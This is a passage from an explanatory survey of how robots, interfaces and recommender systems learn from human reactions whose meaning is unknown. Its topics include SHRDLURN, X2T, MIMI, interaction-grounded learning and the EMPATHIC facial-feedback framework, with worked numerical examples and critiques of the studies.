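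Wrong instructions did more harm than wrong feedback. When 30% of the instructions were wrong, the robot learned the maze in 253 steps, still faster than without instructions, but when 50% were wrong it needed 1,756. *Teaching a Robot with Unlabeled Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2021), a short summary, puts the limits at 30% for wrong instructions and 50% for wrong feedback.

They also taught a real Baxter robot to sort objects, using nods and head shakes as feedback and nine hand gestures as instructions. On the version with 864 states, instructions cut the average training length from 470 steps to 166, and the number of teaching signals from 466 to 215. The robot learned the task within 24 minutes with instructions, but had not fully learned it after an hour with feedback alone. The only teacher was the paper's first author, in four sessions for each method and version, so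 the results do not show how well the system works with people who choose their own gestures or use them inconsistently.

### Teaching a program a private language

A person can also provide the evidence of success by choosing the result they wanted. Wang, Liang and Manning (2016), in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, tested this with SHRDLURN, a game in which a program moves coloured blocks but starts without knowing a single word. Only the player knows the target arrangement, and only the program can move the blocks. Each turn has four steps:

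1. The player types a command in any language, real or invented.
2. The program generates possible actions, works out the result of each and lists the results from most to least likely.
3. The player scrolls down to the result they want and selects it.
4. The program strengthens the links between the words in the command and the actions that would have produced that result.

The program scores each action $z$ for a command $x$ with

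$$p_\theta(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\theta^\top \phi(x,z)\right)$$

Here $\phi$ records which pieces of the command occur with which pieces of the action, and $\theta$ gives each pairing a weight. Commands that share pieces also share weights, so a program that has learned "remove red" and "add cyan" has some evidence about what "remove cyan" means.

The player's choice identifies a result but not the action that produced it. If the leftmost stack is also the only red one, "remove red" could mean removing from the leftmost stack. The program needs to see other arrangements to tell the two meanings apart, much as the agent on the grid needs a range of moves.

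One hundred people on Mechanical Turk each taught the program from scratch. Twenty-two of them mostly typed nonsense and finished the game by scrolling through the list of results. They moved down an average of 21.6 places per command, compared with 7.4 for everyone else and about three for the best players. Most people used English, but one taught the program Polish, and five others made up their own languages.

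The most successful players gave short, consistent commands that resembled the program's own actions. Many players' commands became more like this as they played. "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red", and one player used "the" in each of the first 20 commands and never in the last 75. Players who described the arrangement they wanted, such as "red orange red", did badly because the program could only link words to actions. Those who wrote commands without spaces also had to scroll a lot, since the program treated each command as a single new word.

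For the ten best players, the program's first guess was right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for a version that memorised whole commands. Wang and colleagues raised this to 53% by having the program account for what else the player could have typed. Suppose the program has learned "remove red" and then receives "remove cyan". Because both commands contain "remove", it gives removing red blocks a probability of 0.6 and removing cyan blocks 0.2. But a player who wanted to remove red blocks would probably have typed "remove red" again. Accounting for this lowers the probability for red to 0.24 and raises the probability for cyan to 0.38. The adjustment did not help with inconsistent players, and sometimes made the program worse, because it relies on people using different words for different things.

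### Learning from corrections

Choosing from a list takes effort, while people correct mistakes anyway. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, used the backspace key as evidence of failure in systems that let people type with their eyes or a brain implant. After each selection, the system records whether the person deleted it. It then trains a model to predict, for an input $x$ and a selection $u$, the probability that the person will keep the result, written $r = 1$. It combines this with the existing interface $\bar\pi$:

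$$\pi(u \mid x) \propto p_\theta(r=1 \mid x,u)\;\bar\pi(u \mid x)$$

Suppose an eye tracker gives the bottom button a probability of 0.4 and the one beside it 0.5. Past corrections suggest that after such a glance, the person would keep the bottom button 80% of the time and the other only 30%. The system multiplies the two numbers for each button, gets 0.32 and 0.15, and picks the bottom button.

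Twelve people typed by looking at one of eight buttons while a webcam recorded their eyes. The fixed interface became less accurate during the session, possibly because people moved their heads or the light changed. X2T stayed accurate and improved on the fixed interface for ten of the twelve. The lack of a correction was easy to interpret here because people deleted wrong words and kept right ones in 98.6% of cases, far more consistently than teachers praise or criticise a robot.

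People also adapted to X2T. When Gao and colleagues replayed glances that people had made while using the fixed interface, X2T performed worse than it did with glances people made while using X2T. Testing only on those recordings would therefore have underestimated X2T's performance.

In a pilot study with one person who had a brain implant, X2T chose the right one of four buttons 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for an older decoder replayed on the same signals. The researchers generated the backspaces automatically, so the pilot did not test whether the participant could correct mistakes unaided. X2T also starts from an already calibrated interface and needs a separate signal for "wrong".

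### Control without any measure of success

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, tried to do without both calibration and corrections. Their method, MIMI, assumes that people give more consistent commands when an interface is easy to use. It tries out different interfaces and scores each by the mutual information between the command $x_t$ and the change from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, which measures how much the change reveals about the command:

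$$I(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})) = H(x_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t,s_{t+1})$$

The entropy $H(x_t)$ measures how varied the commands are, and the second term measures how uncertain the command remains once the change is known. If a person uses four commands equally often and each causes a different movement, the score is 2 bits. If two of the commands cause the same movement, the score falls to 1.5 bits.

Twelve people used a mouse whose movements the computer had rotated by an unknown angle. MIMI tested up to 30 angles, each for ten attempts at reaching a target. In under 30 minutes, it found angles that let people reach the target much faster than random angles did. It usually settled on no rotation or on a full reversal, in which moving the mouse left sends the cursor right. People rated the system as improving, but they did not feel significantly more in control than with random angles.

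The reversed mouse shows why a high score does not mean that people get what they want. Each command has a clear effect, but it is the opposite of the usual one. Reddy and colleagues derive the score by adding two quantities:

$$\left[H(x_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t)\right] + \left[H(x_t \mid s_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

The first bracket is meant to reward ease of use by penalising $H(x_t \mid s_t)$, the inconsistency of a person's commands in a given situation, but the second bracket adds the same term back, so it cancels. In the example with four commands, a scrambled layout also scores 2 bits if the person uses all four equally often, even if they keep going the wrong way. MIMI may still have found good angles because confused users got stuck at the edge of the screen, where different commands have the same result.

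The score can also be low when the person gets what they want. In recordings of people landing a simulated spacecraft, a program helped them avoid crashes by ignoring many of their commands. Each command then carried less information about the next moment, so better landings went with lower scores. When Reddy and colleagues instead measured the commands' effect on the end of the flight, better landings went with higher scores. A designer therefore has to know in advance whether people want to control the next movement or the final result.

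### What pretrained models already know

Today's language models and vision-language models, which also take images, have learned how people normally use words from enormous amounts of text and pictures, whereas SHRDLURN started from nothing. They therefore start with a strong prior (a belief held before any evidence from the user) about what "left" means. *MotorMind* (2026) reports that general vision-language models can make many of the decisions needed to handle objects without training for the task. The remaining failures mostly involved picking the wrong object or place, misjudging whether the task was finished, or repeating movements that did not work.

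A strong prior helps a robot choose between opposite readings that fit the evidence equally well, but it takes longer to correct when it is wrong. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that "left" means its own left, while the person facing it means theirs. If each response is nine times as likely under the person's meaning as under the robot's, the robot needs three responses before it favours the person's meaning. If the command were instead an invented word with two equally likely meanings, one such response would make the robot 90% sure of the correct one.

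The same training also helps models recognise widely known gestures, though less reliably. *GestLLM* (2025) recognised the Vulcan salute from *Star Trek* without any examples. In *How do Foundation Models Compare to Skeleton-Based Approaches for Gesture Recognition* (2025), a version of Google's Gemini mostly recognised gestures for "attention" and "stop" but struggled with "left" and "right".

Robots can need extra help to interpret even pointing. In *GIVE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a pretrained robot policy moved towards the object a person was pointing at in 14 of 30 trials. When they drew a line from the finger across the robot's camera image and added a written description of the gesture, the number rose to 26. The line supplies a rule the designers already knew, so this approach would not work for a gesture someone had made up.

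Private words are also difficult. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners describe ambiguous figures to each other over 50 rounds. Pairs of people soon agreed on short names such as "the ice skater", and their accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. When a person was paired with GPT-5, accuracy rose from 54% to only about 70%, although two copies of GPT-5 reached 99% with each other. Asking GPT-5 to write more like a person helped only a little. The researchers ran GPT-5 with low reasoning effort in October 2025, so current models may do better.

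*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) showed that extra training can improve this ability. A simpler solution is to ask the user. *ProVox* (2025) has users tell a robot their own names for objects and actions before they start, which amounts to a short calibration in ordinary language.

People can't describe the electrical activity of their forearm muscles in this way, and a language model can't readily interpret it, so a prior for such signals has to come from recordings of other people. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) describes a wristband decoder from CTRL-labs that let new users write 20.9 words per minute without calibration. Adapting the decoder to the individual improved its handwriting recognition by 16%.

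Other muscle decoders transfer less well to new people, for the same reasons as ErrP decoders. *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget* (2026) describes one that recognised some of a new user's movements without calibration, but too few to be useful. A few labelled repetitions improved it considerably. Corrections during normal use, like the backspaces in X2T, could provide more labels without another calibration session.

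## Learning a reward from reactions of unknown meaning

TICS, SHRDLURN and X2T each rely on at least one signal with a known meaning, such as a nod, a choice from a list or the backspace key. MIMI does without one, but it sometimes learns the mouse's controls in reverse. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) instead relies on the fact that, in its tasks, an action chosen at random is usually wrong. For example, if a smart speaker gives random answers and its owner says "pff" nine times out of ten, "pff" probably doesn't mean the answer was right.

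### A reward the learner never observes

In interaction-grounded learning, each round has four steps:

1. The learner observes a context $x$, such as a spoken request.
2. It picks an action $a$ from $K$ options.
3. The action earns a latent reward $r$, which is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not. The learner does not observe it.
4. The learner records the person's reaction $y$, which can be as complex as a sound recording or an EEG trace.

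An action has no effect on the next context, so each round is a separate decision, unlike the moves in a walk across the grid. If the learner could observe the reward, this would be a contextual bandit, a standard problem in machine learning.

The learner has to find a policy $\pi$ (its task model) and a decoder $\psi$ (its feedback model). The decoder turns each reaction into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the reward. $V(\pi)$ is the policy's average latent reward, and $V(\pi,\psi)$ is its average reward according to the decoder. The learner can compute only $V(\pi,\psi)$.

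Xie and colleagues pick the policy and decoder with the highest decoded reward after subtracting the decoded reward of a policy that the designer knows to be bad, normally one that picks actions at random. The subtraction gives a score of 0 to a decoder that returns 1 for every reaction, which would otherwise give every policy a perfect score.

### Why the comparison works

Let $\psi_1$ be the decoder's average output when the person is satisfied, and $\psi_0$ its average output when the person is not. A policy satisfies the person in a share $V(\pi)$ of rounds, so its decoded reward is

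$$V(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi)\,\psi_1 + (1-V(\pi))\,\psi_0$$

The same formula holds for the bad policy. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,(\psi_1-\psi_0)$$

The learner can compute everything on the left side. The right side is the policy's true advantage over the bad policy, multiplied by the decoder's separation, $\psi_1-\psi_0$.

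Suppose a speaker's policy gives good answers 60% of the time, random answers are good 10% of the time, and the decoder's output averages 0.8 for satisfied reactions and 0.3 for dissatisfied ones. The average decoded reward is then 0.60 for the policy and 0.35 for random answers. The difference of 0.25 is the policy's true advantage (0.5) times the decoder's separation (0.5). Because the decoded difference is proportional to the true advantage, even a mediocre decoder ranks policies correctly. A weaker decoder only shrinks the differences, so the learner needs more data to detect them.

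This derivation uses the same $\psi_1$ and $\psi_0$ for both policies. That is valid only if the context and the action affect the reaction solely through the reward, meaning whether the person was satisfied. This assumption is called conditional independence. If the speaker's owner sighs at loud answers, whether or not they are right, a policy that answers loudly gets more sighs than the random policy does. A decoder that counts sighs as praise would then report an improvement, although the owner is no happier.

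Xie and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has private words for approval, but not for EEG, where each reading resembles the one before. They suggest first removing the part of the signal that can be predicted from the context and action, which is common practice in brain research. This must be done carefully because the reward also depends on the context and action, so a model flexible enough to predict the reward would also remove the information about it from the signal.

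### Telling satisfaction from dissatisfaction

The product in the formula is also positive when both factors are negative. This happens when the policy is worse than random and the decoder reads reactions backwards. The table compares the best score for the correct reading with the best score for the inverted one, assuming a perfect decoder:

| Task | Random actions that succeed | Score of correct reading | Score of inverted reading |
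|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions, one right | 10% | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
| Two actions, one right | 50% | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |
| Ten actions, seven right | 70% | (1 − 0.7) × 1 = 0.3 | (0 − 0.7) × (−1) = 0.7 |

With ten actions, the correct reading scores much better than the inverted one. With two, they score equally, so the method cannot choose between them, however much data it collects. If a music player offers ten songs and its owner likes seven, the inverted reading scores better. The player would end up playing the three songs its owner dislikes and interpreting the resulting complaints as approval.

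Xie and colleagues therefore assume that random actions are wrong more often than right. Their formal condition is

$$\big(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)(\psi^*_1-\psi^*_0) \;\geq\; V(\pi_{\text{bad}}) + \eta$$

Here $\pi^*$ and $\psi^*$ are the best policy and decoder, and $\eta$ is a positive margin. Without $\eta$, the right side is the highest score that any inverted reading could get. The smaller the margin, the more data the learner needs to rule out the inverted reading.

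Brain-controlled spellers use similar knowledge about how often a P300 should occur. If the designer of the music player knew that people like most songs, the player could interpret the more common reaction, rather than the rarer one, as liking.

### Guessing digits from pictures

Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The learner looks at a picture of a digit and guesses which of the ten it is. The reaction is another picture: a handwritten 1 if the guess is right and a handwritten 0 if it is wrong. The learner doesn't know which of the two means "right". It trains on 60,000 random guesses, and the researchers then measure how many new digits it recognises:

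| What the learner is given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct digit for every picture | 90.62% |
| Whether each guess was right | 85.58% |
| Only the reaction pictures | 82.21% |

These are averages over 16 runs. The learner that didn't know what the reactions meant was about three percentage points less accurate than the one that observed the rewards. Both learners' accuracies had a standard deviation of more than four points across runs.

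Training often got stuck on the inverted reading, even though it has a lower score than the correct one. The researchers restarted training when the score stayed low. They also swapped the decoder's outputs if it classed more than half of the reactions to random guesses as satisfied, which applies the assumption about random actions directly.

They also proposed a version called E2G that learns while it is in use. It starts with random guesses only (4,000 in the experiment), then alternates between a random guess and progressively longer stretches of using its best policy so far. The usual measure for such a learner is regret, the total reward it loses over $T$ rounds compared with always using the best policy:

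$$\text{Reg}(T) = T\,V(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(\pi_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy in use in round $t$. Xie and colleagues proved that E2G's regret grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$ if their assumptions hold. The average loss per round then shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it can take eight times as many rounds.

A picture generator can produce 60,000 reactions automatically. At one reaction every three seconds, the pace of the cursor in Iturrate's experiment, a person would need over three hours for the 4,000 opening guesses and 50 hours for the full set. Iturrate's system needed far fewer reactions, but it only had to choose among 25 goals.

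### Why sorting the reactions is not enough

A program could solve this digit task by sorting the reaction pictures into two piles and assuming that the smaller pile means "right", but Xie and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work in general. Their proof uses ten versions of the task, one for each digit. In version 3, a right guess produces a picture of a 3, and a wrong guess produces a picture of one of the other nine digits, each with equal probability.

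If the learner guesses at random, it is right a tenth of the time, so a tenth of the reactions in version 3 are 3s. The other nine digits share the remaining 90% equally, so each also makes up a tenth. Every digit is therefore equally common in all ten versions, and a program that examines only the reactions cannot tell the versions apart.

Interaction-grounded learning can succeed because it also uses what came before each reaction. In version 3, a policy that recognises digits always gets a 3, so the decoder that counts 3s as satisfaction can score 0.9. A decoder that counts 5s can score only 0.01, because even a policy that is always wrong gets a 5 just one time in nine.

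### When the reaction contains the action

When a brain implant records someone looking at a number on a screen, the signal reflects both which number appeared and whether it was the right one. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) show in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* that the 2021 method can fail completely on such signals.

Suppose there are ten contexts and ten actions, and each context has one right action. The reaction is the number of the action, plus one if the action was right, with ten counting as zero. The best policy produces each reaction equally often, just as random guessing does, so it scores 0 with any decoder. A policy that always takes action 1 gets the reaction "1" in nine contexts out of ten. With a decoder that counts "1" as satisfaction, this policy scores 0.8, so the method ranks it above the best policy. The paper instead gives it a score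 of 0.9 with a decoder that counts "2" as satisfaction. By the paper's definitions that score would be 0, but the conclusion still holds.

The 2022 method analyses each action separately. It takes all the rounds in which the learner chose action 3, for example, and looks for a function $f$ of the context and a decoder $\psi$ that rise and fall together. It does this by maximising their covariance:

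$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,\psi(y)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\;\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)]$$

The action is the same in all these rounds, so it can't explain why the reactions differ. Whether the action was right is the only link between the contexts and the reactions, provided that the context doesn't affect the reaction in any other way.

Reversing both $f$ and $\psi$ gives the same covariance, so the learner now faces the problem of inverted readings once for every action. To solve it, the designer has to know whether each action is usually right or usually wrong under some baseline policy. In the experiments, each action was right less than half the time when chosen at random.

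Xie and colleagues tested the 2022 method on 271 classification datasets, where the reaction consisted of the chosen action and the reward. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | All 271 datasets | The 83 largest datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the same action | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| 2021 method | 15.7% | 11.9% |
| 2022 method | 35.7% | 50.1% |
| Learning from observed rewards | 58.0% | 58.4% |

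The 2021 method did worse than always choosing the same action. The 2022 method did nearly as well as learning from observed rewards, but only on datasets with at least 70,000 examples.

A second experiment simulated a person who imagines a 7, an 8 or a 9 while a system tries to identify the number from brain scans. The system shows its guess, and the next scan mixes the person's response to seeing the number with their judgement of whether it is right. The 2022 method identified 89% of the numbers with 1% noise and 64% with 10% noise. The 2021 method stayed at about 33%, which is no better than chance.

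The researchers ran this experiment on a simulator based on real brain scans, with no human participants, and they chose how to mix the two responses. At the simulated timing, the 666 trials would keep a real person in a scanner for about five hours.

### Noisy reactions

Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, return to the original assumption that the reaction depends only on the reward. They search for a decoder that makes this assumption true, using mutual information, the quantity that MIMI maximises. If $\hat r$ is the decoded reward, they minimise

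$$I(y;\,x,a \mid \hat r) \;-\; \beta\, I(x,a;\,\hat r)$$

The first term measures how much the reaction still reveals about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. It is zero if the decoder has captured everything that links the reaction to the context and action. The second term favours decoders whose output depends on the context and action, which makes the decoder less sensitive to noise in the reactions. On the digit task, accuracy was 55.7% without the second term and 81.6% with it.

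This was about the same as the 2021 method's 82.2%. The new method did better when the researchers replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the reaction pictures with misleading ones, but its results were unstable. With 10% of the pictures replaced, its average accuracy was between 65% and 74%, depending on the kind of noise, with standard deviations of 10 to 16 points.

Swapping the decoder's two outputs leaves both terms unchanged, so this method can't distinguish satisfaction from dissatisfaction by itself either. Of the two versions, Hu and colleagues choose the one in which the policy that collected the data earns less than half the possible reward.

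### People who react differently

The 2021 and 2022 methods both assume that everyone reacts the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption for recommender systems, which choose news, pictures or products for their users. Many such systems treat a click as a sign of satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues cite a study in which online news readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. In another study, older users' click rates were more than three times those of younger users.

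In Maghakian and colleagues' model, the user is part of the context and the recommended item is the action. Each user may react in their own way, but the model assumes that a given user expresses satisfaction the same way for every item. The system can then try to infer which item a reaction followed. They call this inverse kinematics, after the method in robotics for working out a robot's movements from the resulting position.

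Suppose an app shows a user one of ten pictures at random. She likes only picture 4, which she double-taps, and she scrolls past the others. Before she reacts, each picture has a 10% chance of being the one shown. A double tap raises that chance to 100% for picture 4, while a scroll raises it to only about 11% for each of the other nine. The double tap therefore carries information about her satisfaction, and the scroll carries very little. If another user liked only picture 4 but scrolled past it and double-tapped the others, the scroll would identify picture 4 instead.

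The rule for using this follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose that each user's reactions reveal the reward perfectly and that more than half of randomly chosen items earn no reward. If a reaction means "no reward", then

$$P(a \mid y,x) = \frac{P(r=0 \mid a,x)}{P(r=0 \mid x)}\,P(a \mid x) < 2\,P(a \mid x)$$

The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is more than 0.5, so the fraction is less than 2. If a reaction more than doubles an item's probability, the item must have earned a reward. How common the reaction is doesn't matter. If a user double-taps everything, for example, all the probabilities stay at 10%.

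The rule fails if the user likes five of the ten pictures. Each liked picture then has a 20% probability after a double tap, and each other picture has a 20% probability after a scroll, so the system again can't determine which reaction means satisfaction.

### Indifference and dislike

Strong dislike can single out an item as clearly as strong liking. Maghakian and colleagues noticed this in data from a real recommender, where their system sometimes maximised reactions that were obviously negative. They added a third level of reward, so that the levels were 1 for satisfied, 0 for indifferent and −1 for dissatisfied. To separate 1 from −1, the designer has to identify some reactions that are definitely negative, such as a press of the dislike button, so the method again relies on a few signals with known meanings.

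Many dissatisfied users never press the button, so the system gives extra weight to those who do. If one in five strong negative experiences leads to a press, each press counts as −5. The other four experiences are wrongly counted as satisfaction, at +1 each, so the average over all five is −0.2. Without the extra weight, the press would count as −1 and the average would be +0.6, so the system would learn to recommend items that annoy people.

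### Tests on recommendations

Maghakian and colleagues first simulated 100 users who reacted with 100 different words. Half the words meant something good and half meant something bad, but half the users reversed these meanings. The system separated the two groups of users and the two groups of words.

Next, they simulated readers of five news outlets on Facebook, using data on real posts. The system knew only that the "angry" reaction was negative. It gave all five groups similarly good recommendations, while a system that maximised comments increased dissatisfaction in three. The simulated readers reacted according to fixed probabilities, and the researchers estimated the true rewards from the overall reactions to each post.

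The third test used millions of recorded interactions with a service that recommends images. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* identifies it as Windows Spotlight, which shows pictures on the Windows lock screen. Users could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The researchers compared their systems with the existing one, whose reward function engineers had designed by hand. The table shows the change in each reaction, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

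| System | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of reward | +7% (0% to +15%) | +3% (−2% to +5%) | +7% (−25% to +27%) |
| Two levels of reward | 0% (−7% to +9%) | −5% (−9% to −1%) | +34% (+14% to +56%) |

The two-level version clearly increased dislikes. The three-level version did about as well as the hand-designed reward, and the paper calls them equivalent where it reports these results. But its discussion section says the new method outperformed the hand-designed reward, and Microsoft Research repeats this. The intervals don't support that claim. Matching the existing system is still useful, since it could save engineers a lot of trial and error.

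In a separate comparison, a system trained only to get clicks got about 40% more dislikes and slightly fewer clicks than the version with three levels. This is better evidence that learning what reactions mean can improve on treating every click as satisfaction.

This is the only test in this line of research with reactions from people who were using the system for their own purposes, but it doesn't show that the system learned individuals' private habits. The data contain only one reaction per user, so the system could learn only from characteristics that users shared. The like and dislike buttons also had fixed meanings, and nobody measured whether users were more satisfied.

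### A softer threshold

Maghakian and colleagues did not prove how well their method learns. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, gave the first such proof for reactions that differ between users. They return to rewards of 0 or 1, but allow the same action to sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. They assume that in any context, the success probabilities of the $K$ actions add up to at most $M < K/2$, and that the best action succeeds with probability at least $\theta$. They also require $\theta/M > 1/(K-M)$.

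The estimated reward is 1 if a reaction raises an action's probability to at least $\theta/M$, and 0 otherwise. This test replaces the check for whether the reaction doubles the probability. The estimate is never higher than the true reward and is exactly right for the best action, so the policy with the highest estimated reward is also the best policy.

When the learner has to estimate the probabilities from data, a sharp threshold can turn a small error in the model into a large error in the reward. With ten pictures of which the user likes exactly one, the threshold is 1. If the model puts the probability of picture 4 at 95% after a double tap, the estimated reward is 0, although the model is nearly right. Zhang and colleagues replace the threshold with a ramp. In this example, the estimated reward rises from 0 at a probability of 56% to 1 at 100%, so a probability of 95% gives 0.89. Small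 errors in the model then cause only small errors in the reward, which let the researchers prove that regret grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$.

They tested the method on digits with reactions that depended on the picture. A right guess produced the next digit and a wrong guess the previous one, so a 4 meant "right" after a 3 but "wrong" after a 5. The learner reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the sharp threshold. With only four runs and standard deviations of about four points, this difference is too small to show that the ramp helps.

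They also used 20,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. For each question, a large language model wrote one good answer and a much smaller one wrote four bad answers. The researchers then told the large model whether the user was satisfied with each answer, and it wrote the user's reply. With these replies as its only feedback, a learner built on another language model got better at choosing the good answer. But no person wrote the replies, and their meaning was hardly unknown, because language models have already learned what "thanks, that helps" means.

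### Tasks with several steps

All these methods treat each action as a separate event. In a conversation, an assistant may ask a question, look something up and then answer, and the user may react only to the answer. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend the approach to such tasks. They posted the paper in February 2026. Their proof relies on these assumptions:

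- The reward comes only at the last step and depends on the context, the final state and the final action.
- Given the context, the final state and the reward, the reaction does not depend on the earlier steps or on the final action.
- The context does not affect how actions change the state.
- The true reward function and the true decoder are among those the learner considers.
- In each final state, either few actions succeed, in the same sense as in the 2024 paper, or all actions succeed with the same probability $c$, which the designer knows.

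The designer has to supply $c$ because the learner can't infer it from reactions. If every action is equally good in some state, no reaction makes one action more likely than another, and the learner can't tell whether the actions are all good or all bad. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that has ended up saying "I don't know", where a designer could reasonably set $c$ to 0.

The learner first practises reaching each final state. It ignores states that it can almost never reach, since they contribute little to the total reward. In the remaining states, it takes random actions and learns which reactions single out particular actions. Finally, it uses the decoded rewards to improve its policy over the whole task.

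Here $T$ counts complete attempts at the task. The researchers prove that regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. The average loss then shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it can take 16 times as many attempts, compared with eight times as many when the task has a single step. The algorithm uses the extra attempts to learn to reach the final states and to collect enough reactions there. It is not known whether a better algorithm could avoid these extra attempts.

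Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task with three steps and five actions. At each of the first two steps, one action usually keeps the learner on course. At the last step, the same action earns a reward 90% of the time, and each of the others earns one 10% of the time. The reaction is "1" for a reward and "0" for none, but in 30% of attempts the context reverses the two.

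The learner can work out which reaction means success because that reaction singles out one action. In the good final state, a reaction that means success raises the probability of the best action from 20% to 69%. After a reaction that means failure, the other four actions each have a probability of 24%. Over 40,000 attempts, the average reward rose to about 0.7, close to the best possible average of 0.729.

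The other test combined about 3,700 examples from two collections of dialogues about booking restaurants and cinema tickets. The learner had to choose a clarifying question and then the correct booking. A language model supplied the wrong options. The average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. Because the dialogues already existed, no customer was reacting to the learner's choices. A live customer might become impatient after a poor question and react coldly even to the correct booking, which would break the assumption that the reaction does not depend on earlier steps.

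## Facial reactions and gaze

Interaction-grounded learning assumes no prior knowledge of what a reaction means. A learner that reads faces may be able to start with some knowledge, because people react to success and failure in partly similar ways. It can learn how facial reactions relate to rewards in a task whose rewards it knows, then use this to interpret reactions in a task whose rewards it doesn't know. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this on people who were watching an agent without trying to teach it.

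### Paying people to care

EMPATHIC has two stages. In the first, people watch an agent do a task with known rewards while a camera records them, and a neural network learns to predict the rewards from their faces. In the second, a person watches an agent do a task with unknown rewards, and the network's predictions replace the missing rewards. The network receives only the recording of the person, not what the agent did, so it can in principle work on any task.

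The first stage is a form of calibration. Experimenters can't easily tell somebody to be disappointed, as they can tell them to press a button for "wrong", so Cui and colleagues used money to prompt reactions. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips, leased a simulated taxi for $4 a session, and kept whatever it earned. The taxi gained $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. It headed for one randomly chosen kind of object at a time and sometimes changed course, which the researchers expected to provoke more reactions. Participants knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that a machine would learn from them.

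Seventeen people watched three taxi sessions each. Fourteen of them also watched a robot arm sort objects for recycling.

### From a face to a reward

A program called OpenFace measured each person's head position and the movements of their facial muscles 30 times a second. The network used these measurements to estimate the probability of each of the three rewards. It also learned to predict seven gestures that two of the researchers had marked in the videos: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. This extra task helped it learn from a small amount of data.

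Unlike an ErrP, a facial reaction has no fixed delay. Reactions were common from 2.8 seconds before an event, when people could see it coming, to 3.6 seconds after it. Frowns and nods typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event. The best time window the researchers found starts at the event, so the network can't make a prediction until some time afterward.

To find out whether the faces contained enough information, six of the researchers tried to do the network's job. They watched one recording of each participant beside a disguised version of the game, and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well such a ranking matches the true one:

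$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Guessing scores 0 on average. The six researchers averaged 0.21, meaning they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, or 78% of the pairs, and was the only one who did significantly better than guessing. Another scored −0.18.

The network also ranked the objects significantly better than guessing on one session per person that the researchers had kept out of training. It mostly did badly on the same people the researchers had found hard to interpret. Reactions to small and large losses looked much alike.

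That test used new recordings of familiar people. Cui and colleagues also tested new people informally, with ten friends at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The taxi used each person's live reactions to update the probabilities of the six possible rankings, and followed the most probable one. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up favouring a ranking that puts passengers first, which leads to the best behaviour. A random guess would pick such a ranking a third of the time. The friends had no money at stake, so their reactions may have been weaker than those of the paid participants.

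In the sorting task, the robot earned $2 for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 for putting in anything else. Cui and colleagues changed the network so that it only classified reactions as positive or negative, then averaged its output over each of eight recorded movements and over all viewers. The resulting ranking of the movements correlated with the true ranking at $\tau = 0.70$. This is good evidence that what the network learned from the taxi game applies to another task. But the viewers had all provided training data too, and the ranking pools the reactions of up to 14 people, while a household robot may have only one or two people to watch.

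The network could evaluate events such as a crash, but not the individual steps that led to them. When the researchers trained it to predict whether each action was the best one available, or how much better it was than the agent's usual behaviour, it did no better than always predicting the average. They suspect this is because a face hardly changes from one step to the next, even when a good step follows a bad one.

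### When the face reacts to something else

The participants sat in an isolated room with nothing to watch except the agent. At home, a person may frown at the news while a robot clears the table.

Suppose a person watches a robot and frowns after 60% of its mistakes and 20% of its successes. A frown is then three times as likely after a mistake as after a success. Now suppose they watch the robot only a quarter of the time and spend the rest reading news that makes them frown half the time, whatever the robot does. The probability of a frown becomes 52.5% after a mistake and 42.5% after a success, so about five frowns provide as much evidence as one did before.

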